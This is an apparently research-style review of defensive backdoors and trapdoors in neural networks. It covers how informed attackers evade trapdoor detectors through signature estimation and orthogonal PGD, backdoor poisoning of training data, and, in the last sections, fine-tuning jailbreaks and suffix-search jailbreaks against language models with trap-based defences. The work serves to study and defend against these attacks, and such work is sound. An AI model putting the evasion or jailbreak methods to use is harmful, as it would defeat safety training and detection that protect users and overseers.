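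Suppose a toy network assigns the label t whenever two activations add up to more than 5, and the trigger produces the activations (10, 0). An image with activations (0, 10) gets the same label, but its cosine similarity to the signature is 0. The trapdoor makes the label very easy to reach through the first activation, but an attacker can still reach it through the second.

This argument doesn't establish whether an attacker can reach such a pattern from a photograph of something else within the budget of 8/255. Carlini showed by experiment that this was possible for the network he attacked. The designers' six ordinary attacks had missed such patterns because none tried to avoid the trapdoor.

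Shan and colleagues' threat model keeps the filter secret, so they could have objected that a real attacker would not have the signature. Carlini therefore described a version of the attack that does not need it. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on many images and averages the activations of the resulting adversarial examples. If the trapdoor works as intended, these activations resemble the signature, so their average is a good estimate of it. The attacker then runs the same evasion attack with the estimate in place of the real signature.

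The more reliably the trapdoor draws in ordinary attacks, the more accurately an attacker can estimate its signature from them. A weaker trapdoor would reveal less about its signature but also catch fewer attacks. To make the estimate, the attacker needs only the model's weights, which the threat model assumes they have, and doesn't need to send any images to the defended system.

Carlini reports that the defence fails against this attacker too, though he gives no separate detection rate.

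### Random neurons and extra trapdoors

Shan and colleagues responded in the final version of their paper, which they posted on 28 September 2020, about two weeks after Carlini published his recording. They tested two changes against his attacks, which by then ran for 10,000 steps. They considered that much computation reasonable for an attacker and did not count it in the defence's favour.

The first change was to compare only a random sample of neurons. This was possible because, in earlier experiments, a fairly small sample from the later layers had been enough to recognise ordinary attacks. The defender could switch between samples unpredictably, so the attacker would not know which neurons the filter would compare.

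A small example shows how sampling neurons could help. Suppose the signature is (1, 1, 1, 1) and an attacker finds an image with activations (1, 1, −1, −1). Over all four neurons the similarity is 0, so the image passes. But if the filter checks only the first two neurons, the similarity is 1 and it flags the image. Of the six possible pairs of neurons, only this one exposes the attack. To evade the filter reliably, an attacker has to avoid resembling the signature in nearly every sample, which is harder than avoiding it over all the neurons together.

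The second change was to plant several trapdoors for each label. The designers expected these to cover more of the space of possible activations and hoped they would also remove some of the model's natural weaknesses.

On MNIST, the oracle attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic design. Reading a random 5% of the neurons cut this to about 40%, and adding extra trapdoors made only a slight difference. Against the attack that estimates the signature, the two changes together brought the success rate below 40%.

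That is a real improvement, but the defence is still weak. If four attacks in ten succeed and an attacker can keep trying with new images, the attacker needs two or three attempts on average. The failed attempts would set off alarms, which might help a defender who can link them to one person.

A better attack may well do more damage, because the random samples of neurons all come from the same network and the same trapdoor. An attacker can draw many samples and look for an image that passes most of them. Carlini and Wagner beat a randomised detector in a similar way in 2017, by averaging over many fixed versions of it. Larger samples should make the randomness less of an obstacle, since their similarity is usually closer to the similarity over all the neurons.

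The designers called their results preliminary and wrote that trapdoors have significant vulnerabilities. Carlini did not test the amended version, and he left open whether a stronger attack could evade it.

### A second outside attack

The next test came a year later, when Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) developed Carlini's second attack into a general method and tried it on four detectors in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They presented the work at a major machine-learning conference in 2022. Carlini was one of the researchers, so the test was independent of the designers but not of the first attack.

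They tested two variants of the attack. The selective variant works only on whichever aim is not yet met. The orthogonal variant also removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other aim.

The experiment on the trapdoor defence used the designers' own trained CIFAR-10 network and a version of the filter with neuron randomisation. The first attack was FGSM, a simple one-step method, which the filter detected with an AUC of 0.994. So before the stronger attack began, the defence was working as its designers had described.

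An attack counted as a success only if it produced a wrong label that the experimenters had picked at random and the filter let the image through. At a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded 100% of the time. It also succeeded every time with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

They then set the filter to flag half of all harmless images, which would make it useless in practice. In their table, the orthogonal attack still succeeded 93% of the time with the small budget and 92% with the larger one. In the text, they give a success rate above 99.9% for the same setting, which contradicts the table. That figure may belong to the 5% setting, where the table has 100%. The lower numbers are safer to use, and even they show that the defence does badly against this attack.

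Bryniarski and colleagues had converted the network from one software library to another, which could have introduced errors, so they sent their adversarial images to the designers. The designers confirmed that the images got past the original detector.

The other three detectors in the study had no planted weakness. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier on the network's internal activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the network's predictions with those of a second network that transforms the image first. The steganalysis detector looks for unusual patterns in the differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the success rate for the better of the two attack variants.

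| Detector | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

With the small budget, the trapdoor defence was the easiest of the four to beat. The comparison is rough, because the networks differed and the steganalysis test used ImageNet and a rebuilt detector. Still, the results show no large advantage over an informed attacker from planting a known weakness, and even a rough comparison should have shown one if it existed.

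### How far the result reaches

Together, the two outside attacks are strong evidence that the basic trapdoor design fails against an informed attacker, at least on CIFAR-10. The attacks stayed within the original budget, and the designers accepted both results.

The evidence against the amended design is less complete. Bryniarski and colleagues describe a randomisation that leaves out one random set of neurons, both when computing the signature and when checking an image. The designers had suggested switching between sets unpredictably while the system runs, which is harder to attack. It is also unclear whether the tested model had several trapdoors for each label, as the designers proposed, or one trapdoor made of several squares.

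The attackers also differed in what they knew. Bryniarski and colleagues gave theirs direct access to the detector, while Shan and colleagues assume that the defender keeps it secret. This difference hardly matters for the basic design, since an attacker can estimate the signature. Nobody seems to have shown how well such an estimate works when the neurons change from one image to the next. The only similar measurement is the designers' own result, a success rate of just under 40% on MNIST.

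I would expect a determined attacker to beat that version too, but this is a guess from the record of similar defences.

A successful attack is also weak evidence about designs that nobody has attacked. It shows that adversarial examples exist for one model and filter. A different trapdoor might leave fewer of them for an attacker to find, or a different filter might check for more than one resemblance. Carlini says similarly of his own work that when plain gradient descent is enough to break a defence, the main lesson is that one particular idea does not work. Ruling out every design of this kind would take a mathematical argument.

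No outside researchers seem to have published a test of any new trapdoor variant for image classifiers between 2022 and 2026. HoneyModels, the 2022 variant that checks pixels, faced only static attackers in its designers' own experiments, so the lack of a reported break is not evidence that it would survive one of these attacks.

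## Triggers that make an input harder to attack

A defender who uses a protective trigger relies on the network's strong response to the pattern to keep its prediction correct, rather than waiting for attacks to run into the planted weakness.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a raw score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", so an attacker has to close a gap of 2. If the defender adds a trigger that raises the "cat" score by 6, the gap becomes 8. Most of the evidence that triggers behave like this comes from research on malicious backdoors.

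### Triggered images take longer to attack

In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks using six known methods, with the trigger on 10% of the training images in each case. They then ran PGD on clean and triggered images and counted the steps until the label changed. For all six methods, the triggered images generally took more steps.

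They attribute the extra steps to the strong link between trigger and label, and note that the gradient is usually smaller for triggered images. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a smaller gradient doesn't make its steps smaller. The extra steps are more likely needed because a triggered image lies further from the point where the label changes, as it must for the trigger to protect it.

However, the label that was hard to change was the backdoor's target label, which was wrong for most of these images. If the backdoor made the network call a cat an aeroplane, it was hard for an attack to change that answer. The experiment did not separately measure images whose true class was the target label, which a defender would care about most.

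The second observation is that when the attack did succeed, at least 40% of the adversarial examples made from triggered images got their true label back. An even spread over the nine other classes would have given about 11%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the attack had escaped the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the network went back to classifying the picture by its own content. When the trigger and the picture indicate the same class, an attacker who cancels the trigger should therefore still have to change how the network classifies the picture.

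Yin and colleagues used these two observations to build Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense, which protects against malicious backdoors, not adversarial examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, attacks every training image, and ranks the images by the number of steps needed, adjusted for the size of the gradient. The defender then gives the slowest 20% the labels that the attack produced and retrains. If accuracy suffers, too many of the relabelled images were clean, so the defender lowers the share by two percentage points and tries again.

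In tests against five of the six backdoors, this ranking flagged an average of 98.35% of the triggered images and 1.35% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, retraining cut the backdoors' average success rate from 99.73% to 0.33% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On traffic signs, it cut the success rate from 99.62% to 0.08%.

These results support the first observation better than the second. When Yin and colleagues gave the suspected images random labels instead, the backdoors still succeeded only 1.26% of the time, and accuracy was 1.75 points lower. Most of the benefit came from finding the triggered images and breaking their link to one label.

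### Visible patches and faint patterns

*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) found that only some triggers make an input harder to attack. Zhao and Wressnegger attacked every training image with a budget of only 2/255 and five steps, then separated the images that resisted from those that did not.

Images with an easily identified trigger, such as a small pasted patch, mostly resisted attack. With BadNets, the simplest patch method, triggered images made up 10% of the data before the split and 0.13% of the vulnerable group afterwards. Stealthy triggers did not protect images in this way. Triggered images still made up 10.04% of the vulnerable group with Blend, which mixes a faint picture over the whole image, and 11.52% with WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

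This conflicts with the results of Yin and colleagues, who reported that WaNet images took more steps than BadNets images and that their ranking caught 97.26% of Blend images. They counted steps, which can reveal a modest difference that a test of whether the label changes within a fixed budget can miss. They also trained without data augmentation, the usual random alterations of training images, because it weakens backdoors, so their triggers may have been unusually strong. Neither difference clearly explains why the order of WaNet and BadNets is reversed.

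Until somebody runs both tests on the same networks, only the result for visible patches is reasonably well supported, because both groups found it. Even that result was tested over a narrow range. Zhao and Wressnegger say the resistance holds up to 8/255, but they plot budgets only up to 4/255 for ordinarily trained networks.

The conflict matters less for a defender than it might seem, because a protective trigger does not have to be stealthy. The budget ε limits only the attacker's changes. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can exactly cancel a faint pattern that changes each pixel by 8 levels or less, but can undo only 4% of the change made by a patch that shifts each pixel by 200 levels.

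Adding the trigger after the attack also helps. In both experiments, the attack could alter the trigger's own pixels. If a system instead pastes an opaque patch onto each image it receives, the patch overwrites any changes the attacker made there, so only changes to the rest of the image can have an effect.

A trigger used in a trap has to meet a different requirement, because ordinary attacks must be able to produce similar activations inside the network. Shan and colleagues' trapdoors replaced only a tenth of each pixel's value, the same strength that Zhao and Wressnegger used for Blend, but over a smaller area. A trigger that works well in a trap may therefore do little to make an input harder to attack.

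### Where attacks on a backdoored network end up

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) give direct evidence on whether a backdoor acts as bait for attacks in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. Starting from clean images, they ran untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, on networks with and without a malicious backdoor. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes. On a backdoored network, more than 40% of the adversarial examples got the backdoor's target label. The pattern also appeared on traffic signs and with several kinds of trigger, including blended and warped ones.

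They also measured how far the internal activations of adversarial examples were from those of triggered images. With Blend, the average distance was 124.22 for adversarial examples made on a clean network and 75.09 for those made on the backdoored one. With WaNet, the distances were 48.13 and 15.85. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activations come from just before the final layer, where images that get the same label tend to have similar activations anyway.

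Mu and colleagues also prove a theorem for linear classifiers, which compute each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. If r is the attacker's change and P is a trigger that the backdoor adds to the image, the theorem gives a minimum for the share of r's length that lies in the direction of P. The minimum grows with the size of the trigger and with the margin by which the classifier separates the training images, but it can never exceed

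(√2 − 1) / √((√2 − 1)² + 1) ≈ 0.38

A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would have a share of about 0.02, so the trigger clearly influences the attack. But a share of 0.38 allows an angle of 67.5 degrees between the attack's change to the image and the trigger, which hardly justifies Mu and colleagues' conclusion that the two are "very similar".

This result, from researchers with no stake in traps, confirms that a planted backdoor draws in attacks that were not designed to exploit it. It also shows that a single trap has limits, since up to 60% of the untargeted attacks ended in some other class. Mu and colleagues use the connection to remove backdoors by retraining the network on its own adversarial examples with the correct labels. When they had some clean data, this brought the success rates of all five CIFAR-10 backdoors below 1.4%. *Towards Unified Robustness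 Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also uses the connection to erase backdoors, and contrasts this with trapdoors, which are meant for detection.

The finding also means that protective triggers can help attackers. If a defender plants one for every class, the "dog" trigger makes pictures of dogs harder to attack, but it also makes it easier for attackers to get a picture of a cat classified as a dog. A picture of a cat may still be safer than before if it carries the "cat" trigger, but it may be less safe if it doesn't.

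### Adversarial training makes triggers easier to plant

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training interacts with backdoor triggers, which matters to a defender who wants to combine it with a protective trigger. They put a small patch on 5% of the training images and compared ordinary with adversarial training. The patched images all came from the target class and kept their correct labels. In the table, backdoor success is the share of triggered test images that the network wrongly assigned to the target class.

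| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the features each network relies on. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fine details that a small change can destroy. A patch that always appears with the same label is a reliable feature that survives small changes, so the network learns it more readily.

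They present this as a danger, because anyone who can tamper with the training data gets a more effective backdoor. But they planted the trigger on images of one class and left the labels unchanged, which is also the natural way to train a protective trigger. The ImageNet network learned the patch well under adversarial training but hardly learned it under ordinary training. Protective triggers and adversarial training might therefore work together, although they did not measure whether the patch made correctly labelled images harder to attack.

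The trade-off holds for only some triggers. Zhao and Wressnegger adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on data with seven different backdoors. Four, including BadNets, succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. But the success rate was 3.37% for Blend and 3.61% for WaNet, because the perturbations added to the images during training disrupted these faint patterns. This gives a defender a second reason to prefer a visible patch.

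Weng and colleagues write that the trade-off can be exploited for "good or bad purposes". The good purpose they have in mind is removing a backdoor, rather than planting one as a defence. Neural Cleanse, the scanner that the trapdoor's designers had to evade, reconstructs a trigger from a trained network so that the defender can teach the network to ignore it. It works poorly against complex triggers in ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a complex watermark from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one.

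The comparison suggests that a trigger strengthened by adversarial training is also easier for an outsider to reconstruct. It isn't a clean comparison, though, because the ordinary network learned the watermark from mislabelled images, while the adversarially trained network learned it from correctly labelled ones.

### When the owner of an object knows what it is

A protective trigger for "cat" helps only if somebody adds it to pictures of cats. Sometimes that is easy, because the person who wants the object recognised also owns it. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. One of its examples is a drone operator who can paint the landing pad.

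This method plants no backdoor and leaves the network as it is. It changes the input to lower the loss for the correct label, whereas an ordinary attack raises that loss. To make a patch for the class "warplane", the method pastes it onto training images of warplanes at random angles, sizes and positions, and adjusts its pixels step by step to make the network more confident in "warplane". The patch exploits a sensitivity that the network already has, much as a universal adversarial patch does, but for the owner's benefit.

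Salman and colleagues first tested the patches on ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although neither the patch nor the network had been prepared for those corruptions. They then printed patches on an inkjet printer, taped them to household objects and photographed the objects from various angles. The network recognised a toy racing car in 83% of poses with the patch, up from 22% without it. Recognition also rose from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot, from 67% to 83% for a model warplane and from 22% to 44% for an eggnog carton. In a simulator, a drone landed more reliably on a pad with an optimised surface.

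These experiments varied weather, lighting and camera angle, with no attacker trying to change the label. The gains therefore don't show how well the patches would work against PGD, which searches for perturbations that increase the network's loss. They do show that a pattern tied to the right class can make recognition much more reliable, even without a planted backdoor.

This method depends on the owner knowing what the object is, which nobody else can confirm. Someone could tape the racing-car patch to a different object, and the network would probably become more likely to label that a racing car too. The same problem arises at a passport gate where each traveller claims an identity. Adding the trigger for the claimed person would raise the system's confidence in the match for impostors as well as honest travellers.

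### When nobody knows the class

Choosing the right trigger to protect a picture's classification requires knowing the correct label, but an ordinary classifier is used on pictures that nobody has labelled.

Choosing the trigger from the network's first guess does not solve this. If an attack has already changed the guess from "cat" to "dog", the system adds the "dog" trigger and makes the mistake harder to undo.

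The system could instead try every trigger in turn and keep the most confident answer. Take the cat from before, with scores of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and suppose each trigger adds 6 to its own class. The cat trigger gives "cat" a score of 9, and the dog trigger gives "dog" a score of 7. The right answer wins, but by 2 points, exactly as it did with no triggers at all. In general, if every trigger adds the same amount b,

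the class with the largest Z(x)ᵢ + b is the class with the largest Z(x)ᵢ

and the attacker's task is unchanged. To gain anything, a trigger has to help pictures of its own class more than it helps other pictures. A typical backdoor trigger doesn't do this, since its strength is that it works on almost anything.

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*. A visual prompt is a pattern that the defender optimises in advance and adds to incoming images, without changing the network. They made one prompt for each CIFAR-10 class, and the system tried all ten on each image to choose one. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.92% to 19.69%. They found that a prompt added to an image of the wrong class could act as a backdoor trigger and push the prediction towards the prompt's class.

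They then optimised the ten prompts together and penalised each one for attracting images of other classes, which doubled accuracy to 40.01%. Two further penalties raised accuracy to 57.57% without an attack and 34.75% against ten steps of PGD at 8/255, where the unprotected network scored 0%. But the system now mislabelled more than four in ten ordinary images, a far worse trade-off than that of the best adversarially trained models.

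The figures measured under attack probably overstate the defence's robustness. Chen and colleagues describe the test images as adversarial examples against the underlying network and report no attack designed for the rule that chooses among the ten prompts.

### One pattern for every input

The circularity disappears if the defender adds the same pattern to every image, whatever its class. Chen and colleagues tested this by optimising a single prompt on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, so that the network would label both correctly as often as possible. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 27.75%, and accuracy under PGD was 16.9% after ten steps and 16.7% after a hundred. With a single prompt optimised only for accuracy on ordinary images, the network labelled 94.48% of them correctly but had no protection.

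Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of a single pattern, which has to counter a different attack on every image. In a linear classifier, adding a fixed pattern changes each class's score by the same amount for every image. A pattern that adds 2 points to the lead of "cat" over "dog" on images of cats therefore takes 2 points off the lead of "dog" over "cat" on images of dogs. Real networks are not linear, so a single pattern can do somewhat better, but the same conflict between classes may explain part of the loss in accuracy.

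Other designs let the added pattern depend on the image. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) proposes using a separate simple model to run an adversarial attack on each incoming image, then passing the altered image to the real classifier. This works without knowing the image's class. By its designers' own assessment, the defence is highly robust. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (2024) reports better robustness with a prompt computed for each image than with a universal prompt. It also derives a distance within which the label should not change, but the derivation treats prompting as approximately equivalent to randomised smoothing, a method that averages a classifier's answers over random noise.

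Chen and colleagues kept the network fixed, so their result does not rule out that a common trigger could work if the defender trained it into the network from the start. Such a network could learn to be robust only when the pattern is present. But the full system computes f(x + p), where f is the network and p the pattern, and an attacker who has both can compute its gradients and attack it like any other classifier. It is hard to see what the pattern would add to ordinary adversarial training against that attacker, so any extra protection would have to come from keeping p secret.

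## Defensive backdoors against other attacks and in language models

Image trapdoors failed against informed attackers because they could reach a wrong label in many ways, some of which avoided the trap. Other attacks have fewer ways to succeed, since the attacker may need one phrase that works on every text or a reconstructed face that looks real. Some defenders have designed traps that exploit these requirements. Others have used protective triggers to defend against poisoned training data and harmful fine-tuning of language models.

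### Trap words for universal phrases

In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) set out to protect text classifiers from short phrases that push almost any text towards a label chosen by the attacker. For example, adding "zoning zoombie" to the front of "this movie is awesome" makes a classifier of film reviews classify it as negative. A single two-word phrase cut one network's accuracy on film reviews to below 2%. To find such a phrase, the attacker starts with neutral words and repeatedly swaps in others that lower the loss for the target label over many texts at once.

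Their defence, DARCY, plants trapdoors that this search can easily find. To protect the label "positive", the defender adds a trapdoor such as "queen gambit" to negative reviews, labels them positive, and trains the classifier on these and the ordinary reviews. A second network reads the classifier's last-layer output and estimates whether the text contains a trapdoor. It uses this output instead of checking the text for the trapdoor words because an attack may settle on similar words.

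Some words make poor trapdoors. "Awful" would be hard to plant as a sign of a positive review, for instance, because the network learns the opposite from ordinary reviews. DARCY therefore trains the network briefly and records C, the average last-layer output, for each class. It then picks trapdoors one word at a time. For class L, it takes candidate words that are close in meaning to the trapdoors already chosen for L and far from those of other classes. It adds each word w in a random sample of these candidates to texts from the other classes and computes

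score(w) = sum over L′ ≠ L of sim( average output for texts with w added, C of class L′ )

where sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine. The word with the lowest score moves the texts furthest from their own classes, so it becomes the next trapdoor. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best word at each step and never revisits earlier choices. Finding five trapdoors per class took about 14 seconds for film reviews.

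Le and colleagues tested DARCY on film reviews (MR), sentences labelled subjective or objective (SJ), a second sentiment collection (SST) and news topics (AG). Against a static attacker, the AUC was about 0.99 in most cases, with fewer than 1% false positives on average. They then had the attacker skip the 20 most effective words at each step, which should avoid words that are suspiciously easy to find. The table gives the share of these attacks that each detector caught. To build the self-attack detector, the defender attacks the network several times and trains a detector on the resulting phrases, without using trapdoors.

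| Data | Network | One trapdoor per class | Five trapdoors per class | Self-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 50.4% | 87.6% | 85.1% |
| MR | BERT | 50.7% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| SJ | RNN | 43.9% | 87.9% | 69.3% |
| SJ | BERT | 41.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| SST | RNN | 39.6% | 89.4% | 35.9% |
| SST | BERT | 1.6% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| AG | RNN | 88.4% | 99.8% | 83.1% |
| AG | BERT | 40.7% | 94.0% | 84.0% |

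RNN and BERT are two kinds of text network, and BERT is much larger. With five trapdoors, DARCY beat the self-attack detector in seven of the eight cases, so the planted weakness helped. The five-trapdoor version's false positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 9.3%. The one good result for a single trapdoor, on news topics, is misleading because that detector also flagged 80.4% of harmless texts.

An adaptive attacker can run the attack ten times, treat the resulting phrases as likely trapdoors, and train a copy of the detector to practise against. This cut the detection rate to nearly zero when each class had one trapdoor, but the rate was about 90% in most cases with more than five and above 98% with ten or more. More trapdoors seem to help because the attack keeps finding the same few wherever it starts, so the attacker learns little about the others. Carlini could estimate an image trapdoor's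 signature from ordinary attacks, but here most of the trapdoors stayed hidden.

Giving the attacker the real detector removed much of that advantage, and detection fell sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors. Peng, He and colleagues (2024) later attacked the five-trapdoor version in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, and its detector did little better than guessing in most of their tests.

### Traps for attacks that reconstruct training data

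A face-recognition network can reveal what the people in its training data look like. In a model inversion attack, the attacker adjusts the output of a generator, a network that produces realistic faces, until the target network classifies the face as a particular person with high confidence. The face may look like that person even though the attacker has never seen a photograph of them.

In *Trap-MID*, Liu and Chen (2024) plant a trapdoor for every person the network recognises. An attack can then seem to the attacker to succeed by producing a stranger's face with the target's trigger blended in.

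Trap-MID uses Shan and colleagues' idea but needs a different trigger. Their small squares look unrealistic, and inversion attacks often include a second network, the discriminator, that penalises unrealistic pictures. Trap-MID spreads its trigger over the whole image and replaces only 2% of each pixel's value, a change of at most about 5 brightness levels out of 255. During training, the defender also runs a discriminator and keeps adjusting the triggers so that they fool it and still produce the intended label. Random crops, flips and rotations teach the network to recognise a trigger that an attack has shifted or turned.

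Liu and Chen trained networks to recognise 1,000 celebrities and gave the attacker 30,000 photographs of other people. They used a separate network to test whether each reconstruction looked like the intended person. The table gives the share that passed, averaged over five trained networks, with the best of three earlier defences for comparison.

| Attack | No defence | Best earlier defence | Trap-MID |
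|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 14.3% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| KED-MI | 56.5% | 32.5% | 9.2% |
| PLG-MI | 95.8% | 89.2% | 6.2% |
| LOMMA with GMI | 67.6% | 48.9% | 41.6% |
| LOMMA with KED-MI | 79.5% | 63.6% | 61.3% |

The defence lowered recognition accuracy from 86.2% to 81.4%. Its results also varied more than those of other defences, because the triggers start out random. Against KED-MI, the standard deviation across the five networks was 9.4 percentage points, as large as the average.

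The trap worked as intended against PLG-MI. Liu and Chen compared the attack's reconstructions with the trapdoor signatures, using a threshold that flags 5% of harmless images, and 78.7% matched. LOMMA did much better because it trains copies of the network on the network's outputs. The copies are never trained on triggered images, so they may not learn the trapdoor.

The same networks detected more than 78% of adversarial examples from AutoAttack, at a perturbation size of 8/255 and the same 5% threshold. One set of trapdoors can therefore serve both purposes, although AutoAttack is not designed to avoid trapdoors.

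### What the Trap-MID theorem proves

Liu and Chen support the design with a theorem about two properties of a trigger. Its effectiveness, δ, is the average log-probability of the label y on triggered images, minus the same average on genuine images of person y. The second property, ε, limits how unnatural the trigger makes an image. Write X for an image, T(X) for the same image with the trigger for y, and p(X | y) for how probable the image is as a picture of y according to the network. The theorem states that, averaged over all people y,

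average of log p(T(X) | y) ≥ average of log p(X | y) + (δ − ε)

The left side averages over ordinary images with the trigger added, and the right side over genuine photographs of y. If δ is larger than ε, triggered images are on average more probable as pictures of y than the private photographs are. The proof uses Bayes' rule,

log p(X | y) = log p(y | X) + log p(X) − log p(y)

The trigger raises the first term by at least δ and lowers the second by at most ε, and the third stays the same.

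Liu and Chen say that this does not guarantee an attack will be misled. The theorem compares averages over two sets of images and does not describe how an attack searches.

The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so δ can't exceed the network's average loss on the genuine photographs. That loss shrinks as the network gets better at recognising its training photographs, which leaves less room for a useful bound. For example, if the network typically gives the right person a probability of 90%, δ is at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and ε has to be smaller still.

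The proof also has a gap. Liu and Chen define ε as a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between ordinary and triggered images. But the proof requires a limit on the average drop in log-probability when an image receives the trigger. Suppose one triggered image in a thousand could never occur among ordinary images, and the rest are distributed just like ordinary ones. The divergence is then only about 0.001, but the average drop is infinite. The argument does hold under a stronger condition that Liu and Chen also mention, that every triggered image is nearly as probable as its original.

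### Informed attacks on Trap-MID

Liu and Chen also tested an attacker who has the trapdoor signatures and steers PLG-MI away from them. They measured how far each reconstruction was from the nearest real photograph of the same person, using the judging network's internal features. The average distance fell from 2,056 to 1,400, compared with 1,174 for an undefended network, so the attacker recovered much of what the trap had hidden. Liu and Chen report that Trap-MID still beat the earlier defences, but on this measure one of them had averaged 1,412 against the ordinary attack. The informed attacker did worse when the public photographs came from a different collection, averaging 1,790.

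Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, later showed that generic changes to another inversion attack greatly weakened Trap-MID. The changes raised the attack's accuracy against Trap-MID from 40.1% to 87.3% on one collection of faces and from 9.2% to 30.2% on another. The modified attack reached 96.9% and 69.5% against undefended networks, so Trap-MID gave little protection on the first collection but still more than halved the attack's accuracy on the second.

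These changes did not use the trapdoor, and Smith and colleagues applied them to every defence they tested. An attacker may therefore get past a trap by searching better, without knowing it is there.

### A harmless backdoor against a hostile one

Someone who poisons a network's training data can plant a backdoor whose trigger the owner doesn't know. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) proposes that the owner plant a second backdoor, triggered by a stamp added to the image. Ideally, the stamp suppresses the hostile backdoor when an image contains the hostile trigger and has no effect on clean images.

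Suppose a yellow square makes the network call any picture an aeroplane. The owner wants to teach the network to give some other label to a picture with both the square and the stamp. To do this, the owner has to find at least some of the poisoned training images. Clean images picked out by mistake could teach the network to change correct answers. Once the network is in use, the owner can't tell which inputs carry the square, and so would have to stamp them all.

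Unlike a class-specific protective trigger, the stamp is the same for every image. It can affect clean and poisoned images differently because the attacker's trigger dominates the network's internal activations whenever it is present.

The defender also has the advantage of choosing the stamp after the poisoner has prepared the data, so the poisoner can't test the poison against the stamp. But a poisoner who expects this kind of defence could still try to make the poisoned images hard to find.

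### A secret prompt for fine-tuned language models

Some companies let customers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. A customer can undo the model's safety training by including examples of harmful answers. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) proposes using a secret prompt as a protective trigger. The company adds a few examples of safe behaviour to the customer's data, each with the secret prompt, so that the model learns to associate the prompt with safe answers. The company then puts the same prompt before later requests, which should bring back the safe behaviour.

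The method's designers report that it preserved safety much better than their baseline and did not harm performance on ordinary tasks. It needs a small set of safety examples, and they do not settle whether it would work during the model's original safety training.

Secrecy is more realistic here than for an image classifier whose weights the attacker has. The company keeps both the weights and the prompt, and the customer only supplies data and sends requests. If the company chooses the prompt after receiving the data, the customer can't include examples that train against it. This advantage disappears if the customer can download the model, because they can then run it without the prompt.

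### Trap suffixes for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce an answer its safety training should prevent. An attacker can build one by adding a string of tokens (words or parts of words) to a harmful request and having a program keep changing the string until the model complies. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the model to disrupt this search.

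The defender chooses 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text. The training data pairs a random suffix s with a copy s′ that contains trap tokens. Let J be the loss that the attacker tries to lower, which is small when the model is likely to give the harmful answer. One training term pushes the model towards

J(s′) + 0.42 ≤ J(s)

so the suffix with the trap looks better to the attacker. A second term raises J(s′), so that even this suffix should not produce the harmful answer. The first term then pushes J(s) higher still. A third makes the gradient point towards trap tokens.

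The fourth term trains the model to answer trap suffixes with something harmless that doesn't look like a refusal, because some attack programs stop as soon as the model no longer refuses. Against one such program, AutoDAN, all the non-refusals from two of the models were harmless, as were 96% of those from the third.

The defence is meant to make an attack either get stuck or produce a suffix with trap tokens, which a quick check can find. Du and colleagues tested it on three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and five attacks.

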